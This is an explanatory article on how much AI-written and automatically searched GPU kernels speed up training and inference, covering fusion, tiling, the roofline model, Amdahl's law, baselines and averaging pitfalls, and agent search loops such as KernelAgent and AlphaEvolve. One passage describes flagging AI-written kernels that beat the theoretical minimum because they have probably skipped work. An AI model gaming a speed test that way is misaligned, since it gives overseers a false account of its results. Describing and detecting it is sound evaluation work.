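# How much AI-driven code optimisation speeds up the software that runs AI chips: isolated and end-to-end gains

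## What is a kernel, and how is a speedup measured?

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built to do many multiplications and additions at once. The two best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which NVIDIA and AMD sell, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, or a few combined operations, on such a chip. Training a model, or using it to answer questions, consists largely of running the same kernels repeatedly, so a faster kernel reduces the chip time needed for the same result.

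Specialists used to write the important kernels by hand, but AI agents and automated search programs now write and rewrite them too. The tools' developers often report that a new kernel runs several times as fast as the old one. The reported gain for a whole training run or service is more often a few percent, and both figures can be correct for the same kernel.

### From a line of Python to the chip

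A neural network's code might include the line `y = relu(x @ W + b)`, which multiplies a matrix of inputs, x, by a matrix of learned weights, W, adds a vector b, and replaces every negative result with zero (the "relu"). A researcher writes this line in a framework, usually PyTorch, and generally thinks about the model rather than the chip.

In its default "eager" mode, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it, so this line launches three kernels. The matrix multiplication goes to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, while the addition and the relu go to simpler kernels that PyTorch's developers maintain. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, first collects the operations into a graph and then generates new kernels for the operations it can combine.

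Many of these generated kernels are written in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code. *KernelEvolve* (Meta's KernelEvolve team, 2026) describes how a compiler turns Triton code into a hardware-independent form, then into a form for one family of chips, and finally into machine code. On NVIDIA chips, the last form before machine code is PTX, a kind of general assembly language. NVIDIA's compilers determine which values stay in the chip's registers, the order in which instructions run and how far to unroll loops. They apply the same default rules to every kernel, as NVIDIA explains in a post on CompileIQ, its tool for searching for better compiler settings.

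So researchers are responsible for the top line, framework developers for the layer below it, and chip makers for the compilers at the bottom. Chip makers and a few specialist groups also write the expert kernel libraries. People with the skills to do this are scarce, and the KernelEvolve team estimates that one kernel for one hardware platform takes two to eight weeks of expert work. New hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. Matrix multiplication gets this expert attention, but many less prominent operations don't. Meta's advertising models alone use more than 200 different operations just to prepare their input data.

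### Fast memory, slow memory

A kernel loads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, does arithmetic on them, and writes the outputs back. It is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer than the transfers, and memory-bound if the transfers take longer. According to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the main memory of NVIDIA's A100 GPU holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Each of the GPU's 108 processors also has 192 kilobytes of fast memory, with an estimated bandwidth of about 19 terabytes a second.

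Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use both kinds of operation. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) broke down the time spent training one layer of BERT, an early language model, in PyTorch on NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the time. Normalisations, such as softmax, which turns a row of scores into weights that sum to one, took 25.5% of the time for 0.17% of the arithmetic. Elementwise operations, which treat each number separately, like the addition and relu above, took the remaining 13.5% of the time. Better kernels have changed this split since 2020, but you still can't infer an operation's share of the time from its share of the arithmetic. For example, NVIDIA puts matrix multiplication at about 70% and attention at about 25% of the arithmetic in language-model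 inference, but finding their shares of the running time requires a profiler.

Fusion reduces the transfers by joining operations in one kernel. Suppose `x @ W` yields an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix with two bytes per number. The matrix takes up about 134 megabytes, too much for the chip's caches. In eager mode, the addition reads this matrix from main memory and writes its result back, then the relu reads that result and writes its own. These two reads and two writes move 537 megabytes in all (b is too small to matter). A fused kernel reads each number once, does the addition and the relu while the number is in a register, and writes the result once, so it moves only 268 megabytes. At 2 terabytes a second, the transfers take about 134 microseconds instead of 268. The pair of operations runs twice as fast, although the chip does the same amount of arithmetic.

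A programmer can go further and do both operations inside the matrix-multiplication kernel, just before it writes its result. This removes all four transfers. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) lists this "epilogue fusion" among the main choices in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library of templates for such kernels.

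The multiplication itself needs tiling. Each entry of `x @ W` requires a whole row of x and a whole column of W, and a naive kernel fetches both from main memory again for every entry. A tiled kernel computes a block of entries together. It loads a piece of x and a piece of W into fast memory, uses each number for all the entries in the block that need it, and then loads the next pieces. With blocks of 64 by 64 entries, the kernel uses each fetched number 64 times, which cuts traffic from main memory by a factor of about 64.

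*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for proving kernels mathematically correct, includes extracts from a tiled matrix multiplication written by a language model. The kernel takes about 300 lines of PTX to do what Python expresses with one symbol. For each block of the output, 32 threads load 16 successive slabs of the two inputs and multiply them on the GPU's Tensor Cores, its dedicated matrix units. A barrier instruction at the end of each round makes the threads wait for one another. Without it, one thread could overwrite numbers that another is still reading, and the faulty kernel might still pass every test.

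Attention, the operation with which a transformer weighs each token (a word or piece of a word) against the others, combines fusion and tiling. For N tokens it produces an N-by-N table of scores, applies softmax to each row, and uses the resulting weights to average the tokens' values. Standard implementations wrote the whole table to main memory and read it back. Softmax seems to require this, because every weight depends on the total of its row. FlashAttention, the kernel that Dao and his co-authors introduced, avoids it by keeping two running figures for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum of exponentials, ℓ. To merge two blocks, the kernel computes

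m = max(m₁, m₂) and ℓ = e^(m₁−m) · ℓ₁ + e^(m₂−m) · ℓ₂

and rescales the partial result to match. The full table never reaches main memory. On an A100, for the attention of GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues cut the traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though their kernel does 13% more arithmetic.

Such tuning becomes outdated as hardware changes. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that the tiling depends on fast-memory sizes, which vary between GPU generations. FlashAttention-3's gains from 8-bit numbers are not available on the A100.

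### Speedup and time saved

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. For the attention kernel above it is 41.7 / 7.3, or 5.7×. The fraction of time saved is 1 − 1/speedup, which is 82% here.

Speedup ratios are easily confused with percentages of time saved, especially when the numbers are small. A speedup of 1.23× saves 18.7% of the time, whereas a 23% cut in time is a speedup of 1.30×. A "15% speedup" may mean 1.15×, which saves 13% of the time, or 15% less time, which is 1.18×. Large ratios can exaggerate the gain. A 10× speedup saves 90% of the original time, and doubling it to 20× saves only another 5%. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on 32 scientific programs for ordinary processors, avoids the problem by scoring the fraction of running time saved, so a 1.25× speedup earns 0.2 and a 2× speedup earns 0.5.

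Even specialists can miscalculate the overall gain from a faster kernel. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) write that a 1.235× speedup on an operation that takes 40% of the running time yields an improvement of 9%. Their own formula multiplies the operation's share of the running time by the fraction of its time saved, which gives 0.40 × (1 − 1/1.235) = 7.6%. The 9% seems to come from taking 40% of 23.5%, which treats the speedup as a saving in time. The difference is small here, but with a 5× kernel the same mistake would give a saving of 160% instead of 32%.

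A small speedup also has to be larger than the timing noise. NVIDIA demonstrates CompileIQ on a kernel whose time falls from 0.777 to 0.770 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.01×. When Liu and colleagues ran the final test once on each of their 32 programs without changing them, the "speedups" ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×. Careful timing requires warm-up runs, many repetitions and a cleared cache. Agarwal and colleagues wrongly retracted a genuine result because their home-made timing loop let the GPU idle between trials, which lowered its clock rate.

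### Faster than what?

The old running time depends on which old code is used for comparison, called the baseline. Three common baselines are eager PyTorch, torch.compile, and an expert library such as cuBLAS or FlashAttention. Zhang and colleagues timed their formally verified *LARK* kernels against all three on an NVIDIA H100.

| Kernel (PTX version) | vs eager PyTorch | vs torch.compile | vs fastest expert library |
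|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 6.12× | 1.73× | 0.75× |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 5.66× | 3.96× | 0.77× |
| Softmax | 2.93× | 3.06× | 3.00× |
| Geometric mean, all kernels with that baseline | 5.50× | 2.61× | 1.46× |

RMSNorm is a normalisation step found in many language models. Here the same kernel is six times as fast as eager PyTorch but takes a third longer than the version in FlashInfer, a library for serving models. A company that already uses FlashInfer would therefore make this step slower by switching. The problem sizes are also so small that every kernel in the comparison finishes in about 2 to 11 microseconds. The fixed time needed to launch kernels is a large part of such short runs, which probably inflates the speedup over eager PyTorch in particular.

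A single PyTorch setting can change the measured speedup as much as the choice of baseline does. KernelBench, the usual test set for AI-written kernels, has 250 problems: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 model architectures (Level 3). In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA H200 GPUs to time kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Level 2 kernels averaged 1.67× the speed of PyTorch in plain 32-bit mode. The researchers then switched on TF32, a one-line option that runs PyTorch's matrix multiplications on the Tensor Cores at slightly lower precision. Against that baseline, the same kernels averaged 0.88×, slower than PyTorch.

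The relevant baseline for a training run is the code that would otherwise run in it, which at a large AI developer is seldom eager PyTorch. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare each kernel with the fastest PyTorch variant they have. On embedding lookups, which fetch table rows for a recommendation model, torch.compile already gives a speedup of about 4× over eager mode, so a kernel with a 3× speedup over eager mode would still be slower than the compiled code.

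### One average for many kernels

Benchmarks combine many speedups into one average, and the result depends on which average is used. Suppose an agent rewrites three kernels and achieves speedups of 8×, 1× and 1×. The ordinary mean is 3.3×, while the geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is 2×. If each kernel originally took one millisecond, the total time falls from 3 milliseconds to 2.125, a combined speedup of 1.41×.

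The ordinary mean of speedup ratios is sensitive to outliers and, worse, can show each of two programs to be faster than the other. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of the speed of AI-written software patches, gives the simplest example, in which each program is twice as fast as the other on one of two tests. The ratios are ½ and 2, so their ordinary mean is 1.25 whichever program is the baseline. The geometric mean is 1 with either baseline, meaning that neither program is faster overall.

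*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) recommends the geometric mean for benchmark suites, where every test counts equally and only relative changes matter. For a program's total time, it recommends the harmonic mean, weighted by each part's share of the original time. Amdahl's law, the standard rule for how far one faster part speeds up the whole, is a special case of this weighted mean. Eeckhout (2024) recommends the harmonic mean for benchmark suites too, but Nematallah objects that this assumes the tests run back to back. The objection is fair for benchmarks, but the kernels of a training step do run more or less back to back, so a geometric mean over a benchmark cannot predict how much shorter the step will get. In the three-kernel example, if the 8× kernel had taken only 2% of the original time, the combined speedup would be 1.018×.

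The average speedup also depends on which results are included. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang and colleagues average only over problems for which a model produced a correct kernel, while Liu and colleagues count every failure as 1×.

### Kernel, model, workload

Engineers can time a new kernel at three levels. Timing the kernel alone gives the isolated speedup for one operation, on input sizes the tester chose and with the chip otherwise idle. Timing it inside the model means replacing the old kernel with it and measuring a complete pass or training step. The input sizes are then those the model uses, neighbouring kernels affect what is in the cache, and everything else runs at its old speed. Timing the whole workload gives the end-to-end gain for a training run or a service. This measurement includes the time spent loading data, communicating between chips, saving checkpoints and waiting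 for requests.

The measured speedup of a whole workload also depends on which steps are timed. In one *Accelerate Bench* task, Liu and colleagues time loading a language model, generating text, saving a checkpoint and recovering from it in a new process, but not compiling the program. Level 3 of KernelBench covers entire model architectures but not the service around them.

The speedups reported for FlashAttention vary widely with what is timed and what it is compared against. Dao and colleagues report 7.6× for the attention computation of GPT-2 alone, against PyTorch's implementation. For complete training runs, they report 3× on GPT-2, against baseline implementations such as HuggingFace's, and 15% on BERT-large, against the record in MLPerf 1.1, an industry speed contest. The drop from 7.6× to 15% is not all due to the rest of the workload, because the models differ and the record-holding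 BERT code was much harder to beat. Measuring how much of an isolated speedup reaches the whole workload requires keeping the model, hardware and baseline fixed and knowing what share of the running time the kernel originally took.

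## How much can one faster part speed up the whole?

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), then work backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient for every weight (the backward pass). The gradient shows in which direction and how strongly to change the weight. Suppose that one such step takes 100 milliseconds:

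| Part of the step | Time |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 60 ms |
| Attention | 12 ms |
| Small operations, such as normalisation and addition | 18 ms |
| Waiting for data from other chips | 10 ms |

These numbers are invented, and real models differ widely. To keep the example simple, it also leaves out the time for changing the weights.

If an engineer doubles the speed of all the small operations, they take 9 ms instead of 18. The whole step then takes 91 ms instead of 100, a speedup of 1.10×.

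### Amdahl's law

The same reasoning works for any number of parts. Let sᵢ be the time share of part i, meaning its fraction of the original running time, and let σᵢ be its speedup. The part used to take sᵢ of the total and now takes sᵢ/σᵢ, so it saves the difference. Adding up the savings gives

time saved = Σ sᵢ(1 − 1/σᵢ)

whole speedup = 1 / (1 − time saved)

An unchanged part has σ = 1 and adds nothing to the sum. For the small operations above, the time saved is 0.18 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.09. The next table applies the formula to other changes.

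| Change | New step time | Whole speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Small operations 2× as fast | 91.0 ms | 1.10× |
| Matrix multiplication 1.15× as fast | 92.2 ms | 1.085× |
| Both of these changes | 83.2 ms | 1.20× |
| One 2 ms kernel 10× as fast | 98.2 ms | 1.018× |
| Small operations take no time at all | 82.0 ms | 1.22× |

A 1.15× speedup in matrix multiplication shortens this step almost as much as doubling the speed of all the small operations. The 10× kernel has the largest isolated speedup but speeds up the step the least. As the last row shows, optimising the small operations alone can't speed up the step by more than 1.22×.

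The law is named after Gene Amdahl of IBM, who was debating whether to build computers from many processors working in parallel. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs went to "housekeeping", such as managing data, which had to run in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve this work but was very unlikely to cut it by two thirds. Cuts of that size would leave sequential work equal to 13 to 20% of the original total, so even unlimited parallel hardware could raise throughput only five to seven times. His paper contains no equations, and the algebra above is a later restatement.

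AI agents for optimising code now use the law to choose their targets. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes a system that ranks kernels by their percentage of GPU time multiplied by the speedup that seems achievable. AMD correctly points out that a 5× speedup on a kernel with 2% of the time is worth less than a 1.15× speedup on the main matrix multiplication. But the score doesn't measure the time saved, so it can rank kernels in the wrong order. Suppose the matrix multiplication in the 100 ms step cannot get any faster. It still scores 60 × 1 = 60, ahead of the small operations at 18 × 2 = 36, even though working on it would save nothing and speeding up the small operations would save 9 ms. Multiplying the percentage by (1 − 1/σ) instead would fix this. The error probably wastes some search time rather than producing bad results, since AMD's system tests each change on a running server and keeps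 it only if the whole service gets faster.

Every improvement also changes each part's share of the running time. After the first doubling, the small operations take 9 of the step's 91 ms, or about 10%. Doubling their speed again saves 4.5 ms, and a third doubling saves 2.25 ms. The share of matrix multiplication rises from 60% to 66% after the first doubling, so the 1.15× kernel, which sped up the original step by 1.085×, now speeds up the step by 1.094×. An old profile is therefore a poor guide to what to optimise next, and AMD's system profiles the server again when the bottleneck moves.

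### Parts that run at the same time

So far the parts have run one after another, but chips often compute and exchange data at the same time. During the backward pass, for example, they can start exchanging the gradients of some layers while still calculating those of others.

Suppose the exchange in the 100 ms step really takes 40 ms and starts when the chips have 30 ms of computation left. The chips compute for the first 30 ms of the exchange and wait for the last 10. If an engineer speeds up the kernels in this stretch so that the computation takes 25 ms, the exchange still takes 40 ms, so the chips wait 15 ms and the step takes 100 ms as before. If 8 of the 18 ms of small operations fall in this stretch, doubling the speed of all the small operations saves 5 ms rather than 9. The whole step then speeds up by 1.05× instead of 1.10×.

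The critical path is the longest chain of operations in which each has to wait for the one before it. The step gets shorter only if this chain does. In the example, the chain runs through the exchange, so cutting the exchange from 40 to 30 ms would save the full 10 ms. Cutting it further, to 20 ms, would save nothing more, because the computation would still take 30 ms.

This is easy to miss in a profile. Adding up the running times of all kernels gives 90 ms of computation and 40 ms of communication, or 130 ms for a step that takes 100 ms. Making the exchange 2× faster saves 10% of the step time, not the 15% you might expect from communication's 31% share of the summed time. The shares in Amdahl's law have to be shares of elapsed time, and even then the prediction fails if a different chain becomes the longest one.

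Overlapping computation with communication can at most halve the total time. According to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the total is the longer of the two times with perfect overlap and their sum with no overlap, which is at most twice as long.

### Kernels that change more than one part

Fusion causes a different problem for the simple law, because a fused kernel replaces work from several parts at once. PyTorch normally runs the optimiser, the code that uses the gradients to change the weights, after the whole backward pass. In *Optimizer Fusion*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2021) instead changed each layer's weights as soon as that layer's gradient was ready, while the numbers might still be in the cache.

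On MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network, fusing the optimiser step into the backward pass removed a separate step that took 16.70 ms but made the backward pass 3.32 ms longer. The net saving was 13.4 ms, and throughput rose by 16%. Timing only the optimiser would overstate the gain, and timing only the backward pass would show a slowdown. Amdahl's law still gives the right answer if the calculation includes every part that the fusion changes, including any that become slower.

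In tests by Agarwal and colleagues on recommendation models, the largest speedup, 6.9×, came from one kernel that does eight table lookups and joins the results. PyTorch does this work in nine separate operations, so estimating how much the kernel speeds up a whole model requires the combined share of the model's running time that all nine take.

A new kernel can speed up a workload without running any faster than the old one, if it frees memory. Suppose the engineer uses the extra memory to double the batch in the 100 ms step. Computation grows from 90 to 180 ms. The exchange still takes 40 ms, because the model has as many gradients as before, but 60 ms of computation can now overlap with it, so the chips no longer wait. The new step processes as much text in 180 ms as two old steps did in 200 ms, so throughput rises by 11%. Training may progress by less than that, because the model gets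 one update where it used to get two and might need more text to reach the same quality.

In *FORGE*, Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026) describe a kernel that saves memory by not storing gradients. They used it to train Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on eight GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each. The standard method, which keeps a full copy of the model on every GPU, ran out of memory without the kernel but fitted in 84 gigabytes with it. Each training step then took a little over 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for the best method that splits the model between GPUs, which has to move more data between them. Training was about 1.23× as fast, but most of the gain seems to come from not splitting the model, so timing the kernel alone would not have predicted it.

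### Workloads that grow

Amdahl's law compares two runs of the same job. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a faster computer rarely run the same job. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had a machine with 1,024 processors and three physics programs in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was serial, meaning that only one processor could do it. For a serial share s and N processors, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of

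1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

which is about 200× for a serial share of 0.4% and 110× for 0.8%. The Sandia team reported speedups of 1,016× to 1,021×.

They reached speedups this large by enlarging the problems. Users who get a more powerful machine tend to refine their simulation until it takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the problem, while loading the program and other serial work hardly grows. If s′ is the serial share of the time on a parallel machine with N processors, one processor would take s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long to solve the enlarged problem. With s′ = 0.4% and N = 1,024, this gives a speedup of 1,020×.

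Gustafson's formula agrees with Amdahl's law when the shares refer to the same job, although Gustafson presented it as an alternative. He enlarged the problem, which changed the shares. On a single processor, the serial part of the enlarged problem would take only about 0.0004% of the time, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives 1,020×.

A developer who uses the time saved by faster kernels for a larger model is in a similar position, but a larger model doesn't increase the gain from every faster kernel. At Sandia, growth enlarged the part that the new machine had sped up. In a transformer, doubling the width of the layers quadruples the arithmetic in matrix multiplication but only doubles the data that the normalisations and additions process. If the time for attention and waiting also doubles, the 100 ms step takes 320 ms, and the small operations take 36 ms of it, or 11% instead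 of 18%. Doubling the speed of the small operations then speeds up the whole step by 1.06× instead of 1.10×, while the 1.15× kernel for matrix multiplication speeds it up by 1.11× instead of 1.085×. Agarwal and colleagues see a shift in this direction in profiles of real language models.

### How fast can one part get?

Amdahl's law takes the speedup σ of each part as given. The roofline model limits how large σ can be. A kernel has to do its arithmetic and move its data, and even if it does both at once it needs at least

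time ≥ max(operations / peak rate, bytes / bandwidth)

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) introduced the model as a graph of the highest rate of arithmetic a program can reach at a given operational intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from main memory. The line slopes upwards while memory bandwidth is the limit and becomes flat at the chip's peak rate, like a roof.

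NVIDIA lists the 80-gigabyte A100's peak rate as 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the Tensor Cores, and its memory bandwidth as up to 2,039 gigabytes a second. A kernel must therefore do at least 153 operations per byte it moves to keep the Tensor Cores fully busy. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes 1.1 trillion operations and moves at least 403 megabytes. At the peak rates, the arithmetic takes 3.5 ms and the transfers take 0.2 ms, so no kernel can do this multiplication in less than 3.5 ms at 16-bit precision without changing the algorithm.

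The fused addition and relu from the previous section is at the other extreme, with one operation for every two bytes moved. Its arithmetic takes about 7 microseconds on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, while its memory transfers take 132 microseconds. The kernel is memory-bound, so once it uses the full bandwidth, it can only get faster by moving less data.

The largest possible σ is a kernel's present time divided by its minimum time. If the 60 ms of matrix multiplication in the example runs at 80% of the chip's peak, the minimum is 48 ms, so σ is at most 1.25 and the whole speedup is at most 1.14×. But according to How To Scale Your Model, NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs usually reach only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak, whereas TPUs get closer to 95%. A kernel already at 80% on an H100 may therefore have almost nothing left to gain.

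Rated bandwidth is just as hard to reach, so Williams and colleagues used measured bandwidth. On a machine with two AMD Opteron processors, a standard test reached 16.6 gigabytes a second, 78% of the rated 21.2.

The calculated minimum runtime can be too low or too high. Hari and colleagues use it to show an AI agent how much room for improvement is left. They assume that each input is read once and each output is written once, so the minimum is too low for a kernel that has too little fast memory and must read some data again. A minimum calculated for 32-bit arithmetic can be too high for a kernel that uses 16-bit arithmetic. They flag a kernel as suspicious if it is more than 10% faster than even the 16-bit minimum, because it has probably skipped some of the work.

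### An "unbeatable" optimiser step

Agarwal and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to the optimiser. They profiled the training of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a language model with 14.7 billion weights, on A100 GPUs. The optimiser step took 56 ms, or 18.2% of the training step. For each weight, they count two bytes to read the weight, two to read its gradient and two to write the new weight. The total is 14.7 billion × 6 bytes = 88 gigabytes, which takes 59 ms to move at the 1.5 terabytes a second they consider achievable. They call the step "unbeatable by construction", and its measured time is already slightly below this estimate.

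The optimiser's measured time of 56 ms is 3 ms shorter than predicted. It therefore moves 1.58 terabytes a second, so 1.5 is not a hard limit. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 1.94 or 2.04 terabytes a second, depending on the version, and a kernel that used all of this bandwidth would take 46 or 43 ms. It would be at most 1.29× as fast as the existing kernel and would save at most 4% of the training step. Real kernels don't reach the rated bandwidth, and the existing one already reaches about 80% of it, so calling it "unbeatable" is only a slight exaggeration if the replacement has to do the same job in the same place.

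The measured time fits six bytes per weight, so Agarwal and colleagues probably ran plain gradient descent, an unusually simple optimiser that keeps no running averages. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps two for each weight and has to read and write both. Even with 16-bit averages, it would move 14 bytes per weight, and the optimiser step would take 137 ms at the same bandwidth. With AdamW on the same batch, the optimiser would take a larger share of the time, so speeding it up would reduce the total time more.

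This calculation doesn't apply when the optimiser is fused with the backward pass, because fusion reduces the number of bytes moved to and from memory. The backward pass calculates weight gradients by matrix multiplication, one tile at a time, in the GPU's registers. Normally it writes each tile to main memory, and the optimiser reads it back later. The kernel by Kukreja and colleagues updates the weights while the tile is still in the registers, then discards the gradient. For AdamW with 16-bit numbers, they count 16 bytes moved per weight without fusion, including the backward pass's write, and 12 with it. If both versions use the bandwidth equally well, fusion makes this part of the work at most 16/12 = 1.33× as fast.

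In Agarwal and colleagues' run, the same change would save about 19 ms, or 6% of the training step, because it would remove the gradient reads, which are a third of the optimiser's traffic. That's more than a perfect separate kernel could save. Even if fusion hid the entire optimiser step, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 1/(1 − 0.182), or 1.22×.

Kukreja and colleagues measured the gain on Llama-3.1-8B, with batches of 512 tokens on an NVIDIA H200. The time per training step fell from 134.3 ms with PyTorch's fused AdamW, which does the whole update efficiently but separately, to 110.2 ms. This is also a speedup of 1.22×, but it's uncertain. The standard deviations over three runs were 14.1 and 8.7 ms, and the reduction in memory traffic accounts for only about 8 of the 24 ms saved. Better use of the bandwidth may explain some of the rest. On Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion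 weights, the speedups were only 1.08× to 1.12×, and the smallest model, with 0.6 billion, ran slower.

The gain is smaller with larger batches, because the forward and backward passes take longer with more tokens while the optimiser's work stays the same. Some methods used in large training runs also limit the gain. If the chips add up gradients over several small batches before changing the weights, they have to store the gradients after all. If each GPU processes a different part of the batch, the GPUs must add up their gradients first, so the update can no longer happen inside the matrix multiplication. In a comparison by Kukreja and colleagues, their kernel used about as much memory as FSDP2, PyTorch's method for splitting a model across GPUs, and took longer per step.

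An agent that may rewrite only the optimiser kernel can therefore barely improve on the existing optimiser step. It can do better if it may also rewrite the backward pass, mainly when batches are small and each GPU has the complete gradient for the weights it updates.

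## How do AI agents and automated search make kernels faster?

Software that searches for faster software is much older than language models. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) trace it back to the superoptimisers of the 1980s, which looked for the fastest machine code for a given job. One early method was to try every possible sequence of instructions, which only works for tiny programs. With 50 instructions to choose from, there are about 300 million sequences of five and 100 million billion sequences of ten. Later systems used random sampling, genetic algorithms or neural networks to decide what to try.

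Autotuners keep the search small by varying only the choices that an expert has listed. TVM (2018) and its scheduler Ansor (2020) do this for AI chips. The programmer specifies what to compute, and the software tries different tile sizes, degrees of loop unrolling and ways of fusing operations. Both use a learned model to predict which options will be fast, so they don't have to time every one. All the options should compute the same result, which makes this kind of search fairly safe, but an autotuner can't use a technique that is missing from its list. *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of warp specialisation, in which some groups of threads only load data while others only do arithmetic.

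Language models can rewrite a kernel's source code, so nobody has to list the possible changes in advance. They can change the algorithm, translate the kernel into another programming language or replace it with a library call. But the new code may not compile, may give wrong results or may run more slowly, so the model has to run in a loop that tests every version.

### The search loop

PyTorch's *KernelAgent* is a good example of such a loop because its developers published a detailed record of how it improved one kernel. It starts by running a working kernel under Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler. The profiler reads counters on the chip that show how much of the memory bandwidth and arithmetic capacity the kernel uses, how many threads are active and what the other threads are waiting for.

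A language model then reads these numbers together with the code and identifies the bottleneck. In one case, the kernel used 70% of the memory bandwidth, 38% of the stalls came from waiting for memory, and only 30% of the available thread slots were in use. The model recommended loading data further in advance and using fewer registers so that more threads would fit on the chip.

In KernelAgent, several workers each write a new kernel with a different fix. KernelAgent compiles the kernels, compares their outputs with PyTorch's, and times only those that pass. By default, it uses 25 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs. Only one worker can use the GPU at a time. The fastest few kernels go into the next round.

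After each round, the model also records whether its diagnosis was right and whether the fix helped. One fix enlarged the tiles in two dimensions to keep more memory requests under way, but the running time rose from 1.09 to 1.50 milliseconds. The model attributed the slowdown to the larger tiles taking up too many registers and too much fast memory. It noted that later rounds should not enlarge both dimensions while also loading data further ahead.

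Kundu and colleagues use an ordinary program, with no language model in it, to decide what happens to each new kernel the agent writes. The program rejects malformed code before it reaches the GPU. It saves a kernel as the new best only if the kernel passes every test and beats the old best by a set margin. The agent may also continue from a correct kernel that is almost as fast as the best one. Otherwise, the program restores the previous best.

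Testing kernels can take up most of the search time. When Hari and colleagues timed one search with 40 attempts, calls to the language model took 21% of the time, while compiling, running and profiling took 79%. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast model would have sped up this search by only 1.27×. Making it much faster would require fewer attempts or faster tests.

### One kernel, four revisions

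The kernel in PyTorch's published example multiplies a matrix by a vector on an H100. The matrix has 2,048 rows and about a million columns, with two bytes per number, so it is 4.3 gigabytes in size. The kernel needs each entry only once, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Judging by the profiler readings, this H100 can move about 2.4 terabytes a second, so no kernel can finish in much less than 1.8 milliseconds.

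A Triton kernel runs as many copies of one small program, each on its own part of the data. KernelAgent changed how these copies divide the work:

| Version | What each copy does | Time | Bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Handles a large tile with many running totals | 9.52 ms | 19% |
| Revision 1 | Handles four rows, with one total per row | 6.80 ms | 26% |
| Revision 2 | The same, but keeps part of the vector in fast memory | 6.20 ms | 28% |
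| Revision 3 | Handles a tile of 32 rows by 512 columns | 4.03 ms | 44% |
| Revision 4 | Handles one row, with one total | 1.95 ms | 90% |

The first two percentages come from the profiler, and the others follow from the running times.

In the starting version, each copy kept so many running totals that it used up the registers. As a result, few threads fitted on each processor, and the chip had too few memory requests under way. Revision 1 cut the totals to four, which made room for eight times as many active threads. Revision 2 avoided some repeated reads of the vector that every row needs, but gained little.

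Revision 3 went back to two-dimensional tiles because they let the GPU fetch memory more efficiently. The tiles were smaller than before, and the kernel no longer loaded data in advance, which saved registers. Revision 4 dropped the tiles, and each copy of the kernel now reads one row from start to finish, 1,024 numbers at a time.

Before the last revision, KernelAgent found that the chip's processors were underused and attributed this to the registers. The launch settings suggest a simpler cause. Revision 3 divided the work among only 64 copies of the kernel, so about half of a standard H100's 132 processors were idle. Revision 4 runs 2,048 copies. KernelAgent seems to have found the right fix despite an incomplete diagnosis, which was good enough because revisions are kept or dropped based on timing tests.

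The final kernel is 4.9× as fast as the starting version, but much of the search went into matching the speed of code from an existing compiler, torch.compile. The final kernel is only 1.07× as fast as the one torch.compile produces, which takes 2.09 milliseconds.

PyTorch's developers also asked Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to revise the kernel over eight rounds without profiler data. Claude got the kernel's runtime to 3.20 milliseconds and kept the same basic design throughout. This comparison doesn't isolate the profiler's value, because KernelAgent ran four workers in each of its eight rounds and so could try more kernels.

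### Evolving a population of programs

KernelAgent continues from a few of the fastest kernels, while AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, draws on a larger collection. The user supplies a program, marks the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator function that runs a program and returns one or more scores.

In each cycle, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with some other programs as inspiration. It puts them and their scores into a prompt for one of two Gemini models, a fast one that supplies many ideas or a stronger one that supplies fewer but better ones. The model returns its changes as pairs of old and new code. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements, runs the evaluator and adds the new program to the database. It tests new programs on small cases first, so bad ones use little computing time.

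The database keeps some programs that aren't the best, because a better kernel design can be slow at first. A kernel with a good memory layout but a bad tile size can stay in the database until a later edit fixes the tile size. This approach is based on two older methods: MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, and island models, in which separate populations develop side by side.

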